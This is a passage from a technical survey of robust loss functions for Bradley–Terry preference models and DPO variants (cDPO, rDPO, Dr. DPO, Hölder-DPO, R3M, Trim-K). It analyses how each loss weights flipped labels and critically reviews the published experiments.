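Many robust fits start from the maximum-likelihood estimate, which can be a mistake. D's maximum-likelihood score is −0.14, and any path from there that steadily lowers the objective ends at −0.91.

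To avoid a sudden switch to a non-convex loss, one can first fit a convex clipped loss, such as that of the Künsch–Stefanski–Carroll estimator with the same clipping level for every pair. This loss is convex because an upset's pull on the estimates rises to the clipping level and stays there. Alternatively, one can begin with little or no robustness and increase the constant gradually, starting each fit from the previous one. *Redescending M-estimators and Deterministic Annealing* (2010) uses such a scheme to locate the point where particle tracks meet.

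Neither alternative finds the better solution for D, which can be reached only from a start above zero. At $d=0$, D is equally far from A and C, so both pairs get the same weight whatever the tuning constant. D's expected number of wins there is 93.1, but the recorded number is 91, so every estimator that weights by the size of the margin lowers $d$. The convex clipped loss therefore has its solution below zero, and gradually increasing the tuning constant from a start at $d=-0.14$ can never bring $d$ across zero.

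Valdora, Agostinelli and Yohai (2017) emphasize in *Robust Estimation in High Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that random starts become impractical in models with many coefficients. They instead construct a deterministic start and follow it with reweighted least squares. *Robust Penalized Estimators for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2023) describes a set of $3p+1$ candidates for $p$ coefficients, most of which come from leaving out half the data according to measures of influence. A league of 53 items has 52 free coefficients and so would have 157 candidates, though halving the data could disconnect some items from the others.

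The evidence on t-logistic regression is more encouraging about its sensitivity to starting values than about its robustness. The method replaces the exponential function in logistic regression with one that has a heavier tail. This makes the loss non-convex, but Ding and Vishwanathan (2010), in *t-logistic regression*, found the method "fairly robust to the choice of initial values" on synthetic and real data. The loss still grows without limit, though more slowly than the usual one. At $t=2$, an upset at a margin of 10 adds 2.4 to the loss, compared with 10.0 under the usual loss. The method also changes the win-probability curve, so that a margin of 4 means an 81% chance of winning instead of 98%, and its scores are no longer Bradley–Terry scores.

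*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) tested the method on an artificial problem on which convex losses are known to fail. The problem has 800 training examples and three kinds of points, all with the same true label. At $t=2$, the method made no errors on clean test data when up to 20% of the training labels were flipped, but its error rate was 22% when 30% or 40% were flipped. A method can therefore give a poor fit even if it is insensitive to its starting values.

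### Neural networks and stochastic gradients

For a neural network, even the ordinary loss is convex only in the margins, not in the network's parameters. Restarts take a lot of computation because each one is a full training run. Concentration steps are also awkward because they require the loss of every comparison under the same parameters, while stochastic gradient training changes the parameters after every small batch.

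The starting point is also uninformative. In DPO, the model normally begins as a copy of the reference model, so every margin is exactly zero. A new reward model usually begins with small margins as well. At zero, any of these losses gives a correct label and a flipped one the same weight in the gradient. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* makes the related point that strong regularization keeps margins near zero, where every smooth convex loss is almost a straight line, so all examples get almost the same weight.

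A robust loss reduces a contradicted label's influence below its starting value only once the margins have grown large enough. At $\alpha=1$, the influence rises at first and falls below that value only when the signed margin drops below −1.44.

The first updates therefore follow the average of all the labels. Random flips at a rate of 10% cancel a fifth of the expected first update but leave its direction unchanged. Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose many labelers wrongly prefer longer answers, and the model learns this preference first. A correct label for a short answer may then have a signed margin of −3. Under the ordinary loss, its pull rises from 0.50 to 0.95, which helps to correct the mistake. At $\alpha=1$, its pull falls to 0.17, so the loss downweights the correct label as an outlier and does less to correct the early error.

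Training with the ordinary loss first and raising $\alpha$ later gives the margins time to become informative. But during the first stage, the network can learn the systematic error or memorize individual flipped labels. We would have to raise $\alpha$ after the network has learned the main pattern but before it fits the wrong labels, and the training loss alone is not enough to identify that point.

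## Bounded and divergence-based losses for direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model with the Bradley–Terry loss $-\log\sigma(m)$. Several groups have replaced this loss with others that are less sensitive to wrong labels. Some of these replacements are robust estimators from the earlier sections under new names, which makes it easier to predict what they can recover.

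Write $u=\sigma(m)$ for the probability that the trained model gives to the recorded preference. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(1-u)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The inner bracket makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and $1-u$ is the pair's pull, which scales this change. Suppose the model has correctly learned a margin of 4. A correct label for that pair has a pull of 0.018 and a flipped label has a pull of 0.982, so one flip offsets about 55 correct labels. This ratio is appropriate for genuine upsets, which occur about once for every 55 expected results at this margin. But flipped labels add to the upsets, and DPO gives them the same pull of 0.982.

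Identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, is even more sensitive than DPO to pairs whose labels contradict the model's preference. It penalizes the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, so the gradient from such a pair grows without limit as the margin moves further from the target.

### Label smoothing and the flip-rate correction

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It treats every label as wrong with the same probability $c$ and minimizes

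$$-(1-c)\log u-c\log(1-u),$$

which has the pull $1-c-u$. Robust DPO (rDPO), from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\frac{-(1-c)\log u+c\log(1-u)}{1-2c},\qquad\text{with pull }\;\frac{1-c}{1-2c}-u.$$

If labels flip at rate $c$, the rDPO loss averaged over the flips equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. cDPO and rDPO therefore change the fitted margin in opposite directions. For many comparisons of one pair with a true margin of 4 and 10% random flips, DPO fits a margin of 2.05. With $c=0.1$, cDPO shrinks it further, to 1.44, and rDPO restores it to 4.

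Neither method reduces the pull of a contradicted pair toward zero. With $c=0.1$, the pull approaches 0.9 under cDPO and 1.125 under rDPO as the margin decreases. The methods differ more on pairs that the model already fits. Under cDPO, the pull reaches zero at a margin of 2.20 and is negative beyond it, which discourages overconfidence. Under rDPO, the pull never falls below 0.125, and the loss has no lower limit. A model flexible enough to memorize every label, including the flipped ones, can therefore lower the rDPO loss indefinitely by widening every margin.

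In *Provably Robust DPO*'s experiments, rDPO had significantly higher win rates than DPO and cDPO, including in a test that trained Llama-2-7b and used GPT-4 as the judge. Its advantage depends on a good value for $c$, which cannot be estimated from the results of single comparisons.

Some of cDPO's poor performance may come from compressing margins. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives an artificial example with 100 possible actions, in which the training data peaks among low-reward actions. cDPO reproduced the preference probabilities accurately, but its policy still peaked in the low-reward region, while DPO moved the probability to high-reward actions. The policy multiplies the data distribution by the exponential of the reward, so compressed rewards change that distribution less. The paper proposes multiplying each margin by $2\hat p-1$,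 where $\hat p$ is the estimated share of people who prefer the first response, so that pairs that split opinion evenly have no effect.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) replaces the single rate $c$ with a flip probability $\varepsilon$ for each pair. The gradient equals that of DPO when $\varepsilon=0$, vanishes at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and reverses direction above that. The likelihood of a label that may have flipped, which Copas used for logistic regression, has the same properties. Its loss is $-\log\big((1-\varepsilon)u+\varepsilon(1-u)\big)$, and its pull is

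$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,u(1-u)}{(1-\varepsilon)u+\varepsilon(1-u)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the pull is 0.12 at a signed margin of −4 and practically zero at −10. Modeling the flips in the likelihood therefore makes the pull fade at large negative margins, whereas rDPO, which corrects the loss for flips, leaves it at full size.

### Losses that cancel random flips

As shown earlier, random flips do not move the minimum of the sigmoid loss $1-\sigma(m)$, because its values for a label and its reverse add up to 1. The same holds for any symmetric loss, meaning any $\ell$ for which $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is a constant $K$. Flips at a rate $\varepsilon$ below one half only multiply the loss by $1-2\varepsilon$ and add a constant, so the analyst doesn't need to know the rate. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this property in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy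 Preferences*, where their method SymPO applies a symmetric loss to DPO's margin.

The argument also extends to labelers whose error rate depends on whether the first or the second response is better. Swapping the two responses and the label leaves the loss unchanged, so the two error rates can be replaced by their average over all pairs. For example, if the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and labelers make errors only on the other 20%, mislabeling half of them, the average rate is 10%.

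The averaging works if the two groups contain the same mix of pairs. Random ordering ensures this for a labeler who favours whichever response comes first. Nishimori and colleagues also want to cover a labeler who favours GPT-4's answers regardless of quality, but in that case the groups differ. Suppose this labeler errs on 40% of the pairs in which the other model's answer is better and never errs on the rest. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ then reduces the weight of the first group to 20% and leaves the second unchanged. A model that cannot fit every pair will therefore lean towards GPT-4's style. If the labeler always chooses GPT-4, the first group's weight becomes −1 and the model learns the wrong order for those pairs, although the theorem excludes this case by requiring error rates below one half.

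No symmetric loss can recover the preference probabilities. If the recorded share of wins for one response is $r$, the expected loss at margin $m$ is $(1-r)K+(2r-1)\,\ell(m)$. For any $r > 1/2$, this is minimized where $\ell$ is lowest, which for the sigmoid loss is at an infinite margin. A 51–49 preference therefore has the same target as a near-unanimous one. In DPO, the margin also measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. When the target is infinite, $\beta$ no longer limits that movement, and only shared parameters and the end of training do.

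Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward ranks all responses correctly, the policy that is optimal for it earns more true reward on average than the reference model. This guarantee is modest, because a policy can beat the reference model and still be far from the best one. They tested symmetric losses on language models and on a synthetic task built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and report that SymPO improved policies despite noisy preferences.

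*ROPO* (2024) combines the sigmoid loss with the DPO loss:

$$\alpha\,(1-u)-\gamma\log u,\qquad\text{with pull }\;(1-u)(\gamma+\alpha u).$$

(*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* prints the second factor as $\gamma-\alpha u$, but differentiating the loss gives a plus sign.) The pull of a strongly contradicted pair approaches $\gamma$, so the combined loss does not redescend. Random label flips cancel in the sigmoid part but still compress the margin through the DPO part. However, the DPO part also keeps the target finite. With $\alpha=\gamma$ and a recorded win rate of 88%, the fitted margin is 2.58, compared with 1.99 under DPO alone. *ROPO* also filters out pairs with large losses between rounds of training.

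### Dr. DPO

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced distributionally robust DPO, or Dr. DPO, which takes one more line of code than DPO. It minimizes

$$-\beta'\log\mathbb E\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\log u}{\beta'}\Big)\Big]=-\beta'\log\mathbb E\big[u^{1/\beta'}\big],$$

where $\beta'$ is a second tuning constant. Differentiating gives pair $i$ the pull

$$\frac{u_i^{1/\beta'}}{\mathbb E\big[u^{1/\beta'}\big]}\,(1-u_i).$$

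As the model's prediction contradicts one pair's label more strongly, that pair's $u_i$ goes to zero. The denominator barely changes because it averages over all the data, so the pair's influence also goes to zero, which makes Dr. DPO redescending.

The formula equals the smallest value of $\mathbb E_Q[-\log u]+\beta'\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ over all reweightings $Q$ of the data distribution $P$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The minimizing $Q$ therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model already fits. A worst-case method, which the name suggests, would instead give more weight to the pairs with the largest losses, including the flips.

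The logarithm does not change where the minimum is, so with unlimited data Dr. DPO maximizes the average of $u^{1/\beta'}$. This is the last term of the density power loss with $\alpha=1/\beta'$, and, as shown earlier, that term inflates margins when used alone. For a single pair, Dr. DPO's target margin is twice the true margin at $\beta'=2$ and infinite at $\beta'=1$, as it is for the sigmoid loss.

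Small batches weaken Dr. DPO if the program computes the average within each batch, because the weights in a batch then always average 1. With one pair per batch, the weight is 1 and Dr. DPO is the same as ordinary DPO. With two pairs, a flipped pair loses weight only if the other pair fits better.

### Hölder-DPO and its redescending theorem

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, start from the fact that DPO minimizes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and replace it with a Hölder divergence. This is a family that contains the density power divergence and a version of the gamma-divergence. For a data distribution $p$ and a model $q$, the part that depends on the model is

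$$S_\gamma(p,q)=\phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbb E_p[q^\gamma]}{\int q^{1+\gamma}}\right)\int q^{1+\gamma}.$$

The function $\phi$ determines the member of the family. The density power divergence, given by $\phi(h)=\gamma-(1+\gamma)h$, was chosen so that the contamination rate could also be estimated. The gamma-divergence version does not change when the model is rescaled, so it cannot estimate that rate directly.

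Their theorem describes the influence of a flipped pair as the model gives the true winner, which is recorded as the loser, an ever higher reward. The influence is proportional to $u^\gamma(1-u)$ times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and it vanishes because $u$ goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the gradients are bounded, so it does not cover pairs with extreme features.

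Fujisawa and colleagues also claim that no earlier variant of DPO redescends. This is correct for DPO, IPO, cDPO and rDPO, but wrong for Dr. DPO. (They print the cDPO loss with a minus sign between its two terms, which makes it a multiple of the rDPO loss, but the conclusion holds for either sign.) For Dr. DPO, their appendix first gives the correct gradient, with a denominator that averages over the whole data set. The influence function is a limit as the share of flips goes to zero, so the denominator should become an average over clean data. The theorem instead uses an average over the flips alone, as if the batch contained nothing else. If all flips are of one kind, the numerator and denominator are then equal, the weight is 1, and Dr. DPO appears to behave like DPO.

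### The loss that Hölder-DPO actually trains

The theory treats $\sigma(m)$ as a probability distribution over all possible combinations of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The integral $\int q^{1+\gamma}$ then runs over every such combination and is intractable. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with an average over the training pairs, which gives the loss

$$L_\gamma(u)=-(1+\gamma)\,u^\gamma+\gamma\,u^{1+\gamma}.$$

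They concede that the approximation is coarse and suggest importance sampling as a possible improvement. Computing the integral exactly is simpler. Any given pair of responses has only two possible outcomes, with probabilities $u$ and $1-u$, so the integral reduces to $u^{1+\gamma}+(1-u)^{1+\gamma}$. The exact loss needs just one more term, $\gamma(1-u)^{1+\gamma}$.

Leaving that term out changes what the method estimates. The pull of the trained loss is

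$$\gamma(1+\gamma)\,u^\gamma(1-u)^2,$$

which still fades for contradicted pairs, so the loss does redescend. But if one response wins a share $r$ of the comparisons of a pair, setting the average pull to zero gives

$$m=\frac{1}{2-\gamma}\,\log\frac{r}{1-r}\qquad(\gamma<2).$$

This is the true margin only at $\gamma=1$, where the loss is $(1-u)^2-1$, the Brier score up to a constant. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the fitted margin falls to half the true one, and the method does not reduce to DPO, whereas the exact divergence would.

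The default in the experiments is $\gamma=2$, where $L_2(u)=-3u^2+2u^3$. Adding the loss for a label to the loss for its reverse gives

$$L_2(u)+L_2(1-u)=-1.$$

The default loss is therefore symmetric, with a pull, $6u^2(1-u)^2$, of the same size for a label and its reverse. It resists random flips through the same cancellation as SymPO and, like SymPO, does not recover preference probabilities. Including the missing term would give $3(1-u)^2-1$, the Brier score again. The experiments at $\gamma=2$ thus test a symmetric loss rather than the density power divergence that motivates it.

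When $\gamma$ exceeds 2, the formula gives a maximum of the expected loss instead of a minimum. At $\gamma=4$ and $r=0.88$, this maximum is at $m=-1.0$. A model that starts at a margin of zero still moves in the right direction, but one that has already learned a margin below $-1.0$ moves further in the wrong direction.

The table compares the losses. Pulls are given relative to their size at a margin of zero, where every pair starts in DPO training. The last column gives the fitted margin for a single pair with a recorded win rate of 88%, which corresponds to a margin of 1.99 if there are no flips.

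| Loss | Pull at 4 | Pull at −2 | Pull at −4 | Pull at −10 | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.04 | 1.76 | 1.96 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| cDPO, $c=0.1$ | −0.21 | 1.95 | 2.21 | 2.25 | 1.41 |
| rDPO, $c=0.1$ | 0.23 | 1.61 | 1.77 | 1.80 | 3.66 |
| ROPO, $\alpha=\gamma$ | 0.05 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.58 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=2$ | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 3.98 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.0002 | infinite |
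| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma=1$ | 0.003 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.0004 | 1.99 |
| Hölder-DPO, $\gamma=2$ | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.005 | below 0.0001 | infinite |

### Estimating the contamination rate

Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model by a free factor $\xi$, following Kanamori and Fujisawa's enlarged models. The best $\xi$ is close to the share of clean data if the flips have almost no probability under the model, meaning that the average of $u^\gamma$ over the flips is near zero at the true parameters. The model must also be able to represent the true preferences exactly. At $\gamma=2$, $u^\gamma$ is 0.0003 for a flip at a margin of 4, but 0.07 at a margin of 1 and 0.25 for an even match.

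The approximation causes trouble here too. When averages over the data replace the integral, the estimate of $\xi$ can never be below 1, so it would never report any contamination. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply it by the average of $u$. Their estimate of the contamination rate is then

$$\hat\varepsilon=1-\frac{\overline{u}\;\overline{u^\gamma}}{\overline{u^{1+\gamma}}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(u,u^\gamma)}{\overline{u^{1+\gamma}}},$$

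where a bar denotes an average over the training pairs and Cov is the covariance. If the model gives every clean label probability 1 and every flip probability 0, the estimate is exactly right.

The second form shows that the estimate measures how widely the fitted probabilities are spread. At the start of training, every $u$ is 0.5, so the estimate is zero whatever the labels are. It is also zero if the model has memorized every label. Genuine upsets, however, count as contamination. Suppose that no label is wrong and that labelers choose the higher-scoring response in 84% of pairs, the rate implied by the agreement among InstructGPT's labelers if none of them made mistakes. A model with exactly the right probabilities then gives an estimate of 13% at $\gamma=2$. A model that pushes its margins towards infinity, as the default loss encourages, gives 16%, which is the share of upsets.

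To find the flipped labels, the method ranks the pairs by $u$ and flags the lowest ones, up to the estimated number of flips. Each flagged pair has a label that disagrees with the trained model's prediction.

### Experiments with Hölder-DPO

The main controlled test used IMDb, a collection of film reviews. GPT2-large completed the opening words of each review four times, and a sentiment classifier ranked the completions. Fujisawa and colleagues kept pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1 and trained on 10,000 of them, with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped at random. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate, and its reward fell only slightly as the rate rose. Hölder-DPO's estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% and too low beyond that.

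The next table shows the effect of $\gamma$ when 40% of the labels were flipped. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were flipped. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of flipped pairs that the method flagged.

| $\gamma$ | Average reward | Estimated rate | Precision | Flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
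| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The only Fisher-consistent setting, $\gamma=1$, did worst, which makes sense for this data. The classifier labeled the pairs deterministically, so there were no genuine upsets and the ideal margin for every pair was infinite. A loss that recovers the recorded probabilities would aim for a 60–40 split, a margin of only 0.41. At $\gamma=1$, such a fit would give an estimated contamination rate of 3%. The reported 25% means the fitted probabilities were much more spread out, probably because the model had memorized some labels.

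The estimated rate matches the true rate at $\gamma=6$, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. For any fixed set of fitted probabilities, the estimate rises with $\gamma$, so some value of $\gamma$ is likely to produce a match.

The same difference in targets may explain why Hölder-DPO kept improving during training while the other methods levelled off early. DPO's target margin of 0.41 stops it from moving far from the reference model, while the symmetric loss has no such limit. Fujisawa and colleagues interpret the continued improvement as resistance to overfitting. All methods used $\beta=0.1$. A smaller $\beta$ lets DPO move further for the same margin, so tuning $\beta$ separately for each method might narrow the gap.

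The second test used Golden HH, a version of the HH-RLHF preferences in which curators replaced low-quality responses with answers from GPT-4. The experimenters again flipped up to 40% of the labels. A judge model then compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the test set. (Fujisawa and colleagues call the result the GPT-4 win rate, but their list of models gives the judge as GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model.) Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both base models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, and with Phi-2 it was the only method to exceed 50%. It also estimated the flip rate and identified the flipped pairs almost perfectly. Because the preferred answers come from GPT-4, a model can learn to recognize them by their style. Nearly every flipped label then strongly contradicts the model's learned preference, which is the easiest case for a redescending loss.

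A test on OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, used larger models and 40% flips. The win rates were as follows.

| Method | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The two redescending methods came first and second, and rDPO did slightly worse than DPO, contrary to the results in *Provably Robust DPO*.

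Fujisawa and colleagues then applied Hölder-DPO to the original HH data without adding flips, and estimated that about 25% of it was contaminated. Removing the flagged pairs improved the win rate of every method. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the remaining data did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset.

The improvement shows that the flagged pairs were unhelpful for this measure, but not that their labels were wrong. As calculated above, error-free data would also give a 25% estimate if labelers chose the lower-scoring response a quarter of the time. The published examples of removed pairs are also ambiguous. In one, a user asks where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. Both answers help, and the labeler preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count this as a flip because the other answer is more helpful, but a labeler trying to avoid harm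 would have made the same choice. They acknowledge that their method treats the majority view as the truth and minority views as noise, and advise against using it where minority opinions matter.

### Evidence from other groups

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and Dr. DPO with their own method, DPO-PRO. DPO-PRO requires an estimated preference probability $q$ for each pair and trains on the least favourable probability within $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ of $q$. This penalizes confident margins on uncertain pairs. When the model contradicts a pair, the adjustment increases the pair's pull on the model instead of letting it fade. If the labels only name a winner, $q$ is 0 or 1 and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO.

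They trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, a set of 60,000 preference pairs, after mixing each preference probability with its reverse. The table gives win rates in percent, first according to a reward model and then according to GPT-4o mini.

| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
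| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

With 30% of the preference labels flipped, Dr. DPO beat DPO by 0.9 points on one measure and 2.6 on the other. Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO outperforms both methods at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but at 30% it scored below both for every $\rho$ they tried. It led at 60%, where most labels are wrong and a method benefits from learning less from them. The batch size was 2, which may have kept Dr. DPO close to DPO.

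A second experiment, on writing reward functions for a public health programme, gave more erratic results. Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 40.0% without flips to 54.8% with 30% flips, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Flips should not improve a method by 15 points, so the differences in this experiment probably include a lot of chance variation.

Ordinary DPO can also tolerate many random flips if the only goal is to choose the better response. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove this for DPO, IPO and SLiC in a simplified model where preferred and rejected cases form two clusters. If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, the error on new pairs stays close to zero for flip rates up to a limit slightly below one half, and this limit approaches one half as the sample grows. The proof covers a limited number of training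 steps, before the loss has fallen far. At that stage most margins are still small, and robust losses would weight the pairs much as DPO does.

Their experiments with Llama models agree with the theory. They used two sets of statements about AI behaviour and flipped up to half of the labels. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates on the set whose two kinds of statement the model represented as more distinct, while on the other set it soon declined almost linearly. An instruction-tuned model separated the statements better than the base model and was more robust.

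Im and Li conclude that practitioners should prefer a noise-aware method such as Dr. DPO when the data are poorly separated. The form of the redescending losses gives some reason to doubt this, because they reduce a pair's influence only when the model gives its label a very low probability, and few flipped labels get such a low probability when the data are poorly separated. When the data are well separated, flipped labels are easy to recognize, but Im and Li's results suggest that ordinary DPO then already ranks most pairs correctly. Redescending losses are therefore most clearly useful in a case outside Im and Li's theory, where the flips are concentrated on particular kinds of pairs and the rest of the data is good enough for the model to give those flipped labels a very low probability.

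## Trimming, clipping and reweighting preference pairs

Some robust methods keep the Bradley–Terry loss but give each preference pair its own parameter, such as a weight or a shift in its margin. A pair that contradicts the model can then have less influence, while the model trains on the others as usual. Solving for these parameters often yields a single loss for all pairs, and the method's properties then follow from the earlier theory.

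### R3M clips the pull

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, gives pair $i$ a shift $\delta_i$, so that the recorded label has probability $\sigma(m_i+\delta_i)$, and minimizes

$$\sum_i\big[-\log\sigma(m_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|\big].$$

A positive shift makes a contradicted label more probable without changing the scores. The penalty $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, keeps most shifts at zero.

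For a fixed margin, raising the shift lowers the first term at the rate $1-\sigma(m+\delta)$ and raises the penalty at the rate $\lambda$. The best shift is therefore zero if the pair's pull, $1-\sigma(m)$, is at most $\lambda$. Otherwise the shift grows until the two rates are equal, which happens when $m+\delta$ reaches $m_\lambda=\log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$. Substituting the best shift gives

$$\rho_\lambda(m)=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(m)&\text{if } m\ge m_\lambda,\\ -\log(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,(m_\lambda-m)&\text{if } m<m_\lambda.\end{cases}$$

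This loss replaces the steepest part of the ordinary loss with a straight line, as Huber's loss does with the outer parts of a parabola. The pull is $\min\{1-\sigma(m),\lambda\}$. The loss is convex in the margin but does not redescend, since the pull stays at $\lambda$ however strongly a pair is contradicted.

In DPO, every margin starts at zero, where the pull is 0.5. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, R3M clips every pair at the start of training, including the correctly labeled ones. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 or more, a contradicted pair keeps at least half of its unclipped pull.

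R3M also lacks the correction term that makes clipping Fisher consistent, so at $\lambda=0.5$ a pair with an 88% win rate gets a margin of 2.61 instead of 1.99. In the running example, the fitted step is 2.55 on the clean data, compared with 1.98 under maximum likelihood. With 20 A–C flips, it is 1.65 compared with 1.13. Clipping raises both estimates by a similar amount, which brings the corrupted-data estimate closer to the true value of 2 but moves the clean-data estimate away from it.

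### R3M's guarantee and experiments

Bukharin and colleagues prove that, for a finite table of rewards, the squared error is at most a constant times $(s+d)/n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs, $d$ is the number of combinations of prompt and response, and $s$ is the number of pairs whose true shift is not zero. This bound has the same order as on clean data if $s$ is no larger than $d$. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, $s/n$ stays constant as $n$ grows, and the bound does not go to zero.

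The theorem describes ordinary maximum likelihood, so it does not show that clipping helps. It sets the penalty to $1/n$ in an objective that averages the log-likelihood but sums the penalties, which is equivalent to $\lambda=1$ in the formula above. A pull is always below 1, so every estimated shift is zero.

In the experiments, R3M learned rewards for three simulated robots from artificial labels and beat the standard method on every task and with every model of labeling noise. In one noise model, the label follows $\sigma(\Delta r/\tau)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in reward and $\tau$ is between 1 and 3. This is a Bradley–Terry model with all rewards divided by $\tau$, so it already accounts for upsets and there are no outliers to remove. The gain there must come from something else, perhaps the wider margins. Another noise model, in which labelers give too much weight to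 the end of a sequence, does produce systematic errors.

Bukharin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B for dialogue and summarization, with Claude 3 as the judge. The DPO version of R3M beat DPO on both tasks, with and without added random label flips. They infer that the original data very likely contain a small percentage of corrupted labels. However, wider margins could produce the same improvement on data without errors.

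### Trimming by potential impact

Trimmed likelihood drops the labels that fit worst. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, instead drop the pairs whose labels could do the most damage if someone had reversed them. Their theory covers log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\exp(\psi(x,y)^\top\theta)$ for fixed features $\psi$. The DPO margin is then

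$$m=\beta\,(v^\top\theta-b),\qquad v=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l),$$

where $b$ comes from the reference model. The gradient of the pair's loss is $-\beta(1-u)v$, with $u=\sigma(m)$. Reversing the label changes the sign of $v$ and replaces $u$ with $1-u$, which gives the gradient $\beta uv$. The difference is

$$\beta uv+\beta(1-u)v=\beta v.$$

The fitted probability cancels, so an analyst can calculate the size of the possible change, $\beta\|v\|$, before training. This size is the same whichever response the label favours, so flipping a label does not change the pair's rank.

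Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the largest values, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives the pair at rank $r\le K$ the weight $\exp(-(K+1-r)/\tau)$. With the main experiment's settings, $K=48{,}000$ and $\tau=20{,}000$, the top pair keeps 9% of its weight, and the $K$ pairs together keep 38% of their total weight.

This rule ignores who won, unlike trimming by likelihood, so it does not inflate the margins in a correctly specified model. The covariate weights of Victoria-Feser and others have the same property. The rule is not designed to detect flipped labels, and it discards pairs with very different responses, which may be the most informative. It is also useless in a league with one score per item, because every covariate vector there has length $\sqrt2$, so all the values are equal.

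### Clean bias and surviving flips

Yang and colleagues measure robustness against the fit that DPO would give on the full data with correct labels. Let $F$ be that clean objective, $F_G$ the clean objective on the $N-K$ pairs that remain, and $\tilde F_G$ the one with the flipped labels. Then

$$\nabla\tilde F_G-\nabla F=\big(\nabla F_G-\nabla F\big)+\frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{\text{flips kept}}\beta v_i .$$

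The first term is the bias from discarding good data, and the second is the effect of the flips that survive. Write $S_K$ for the sum of the $K$ largest impacts and $\delta_K$ for the next largest. The two terms have sizes of at most

$$\frac{K\delta_K+S_K}{N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{K\delta_K}{N-K}.$$

Without trimming, $K$ flips can change the gradient by at most $S_K/N$. The bound for Trim-K is never smaller than that, because its first term contains $S_K/N$. If all impacts equal 1 and $K$ is 30% of the data, the bounds are 0.30 for plain DPO and 1.03 for Trim-K. The actual bias may be far below its bound, but the bounds alone do not justify trimming.

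The theory converts results about gradients into results about parameters by dividing by the curvature of the loss, and it assumes that training stays in a bounded region. Adding a quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference parameters increases the curvature but also increases the bias.

### Results for Trim-K

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a data set based on Reddit votes. The policy was linear in 384 features from a frozen sentence encoder, so no language model was trained. In the corrupted versions, 30% of the labels were flipped. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy that DPO learned on clean labels, over 100 candidate responses per prompt. In the last column, an attacker chose which labels to flip to steer training towards a particular policy.

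| Method | No flips | Random flips | Flips in the highest-impact pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with quadratic penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
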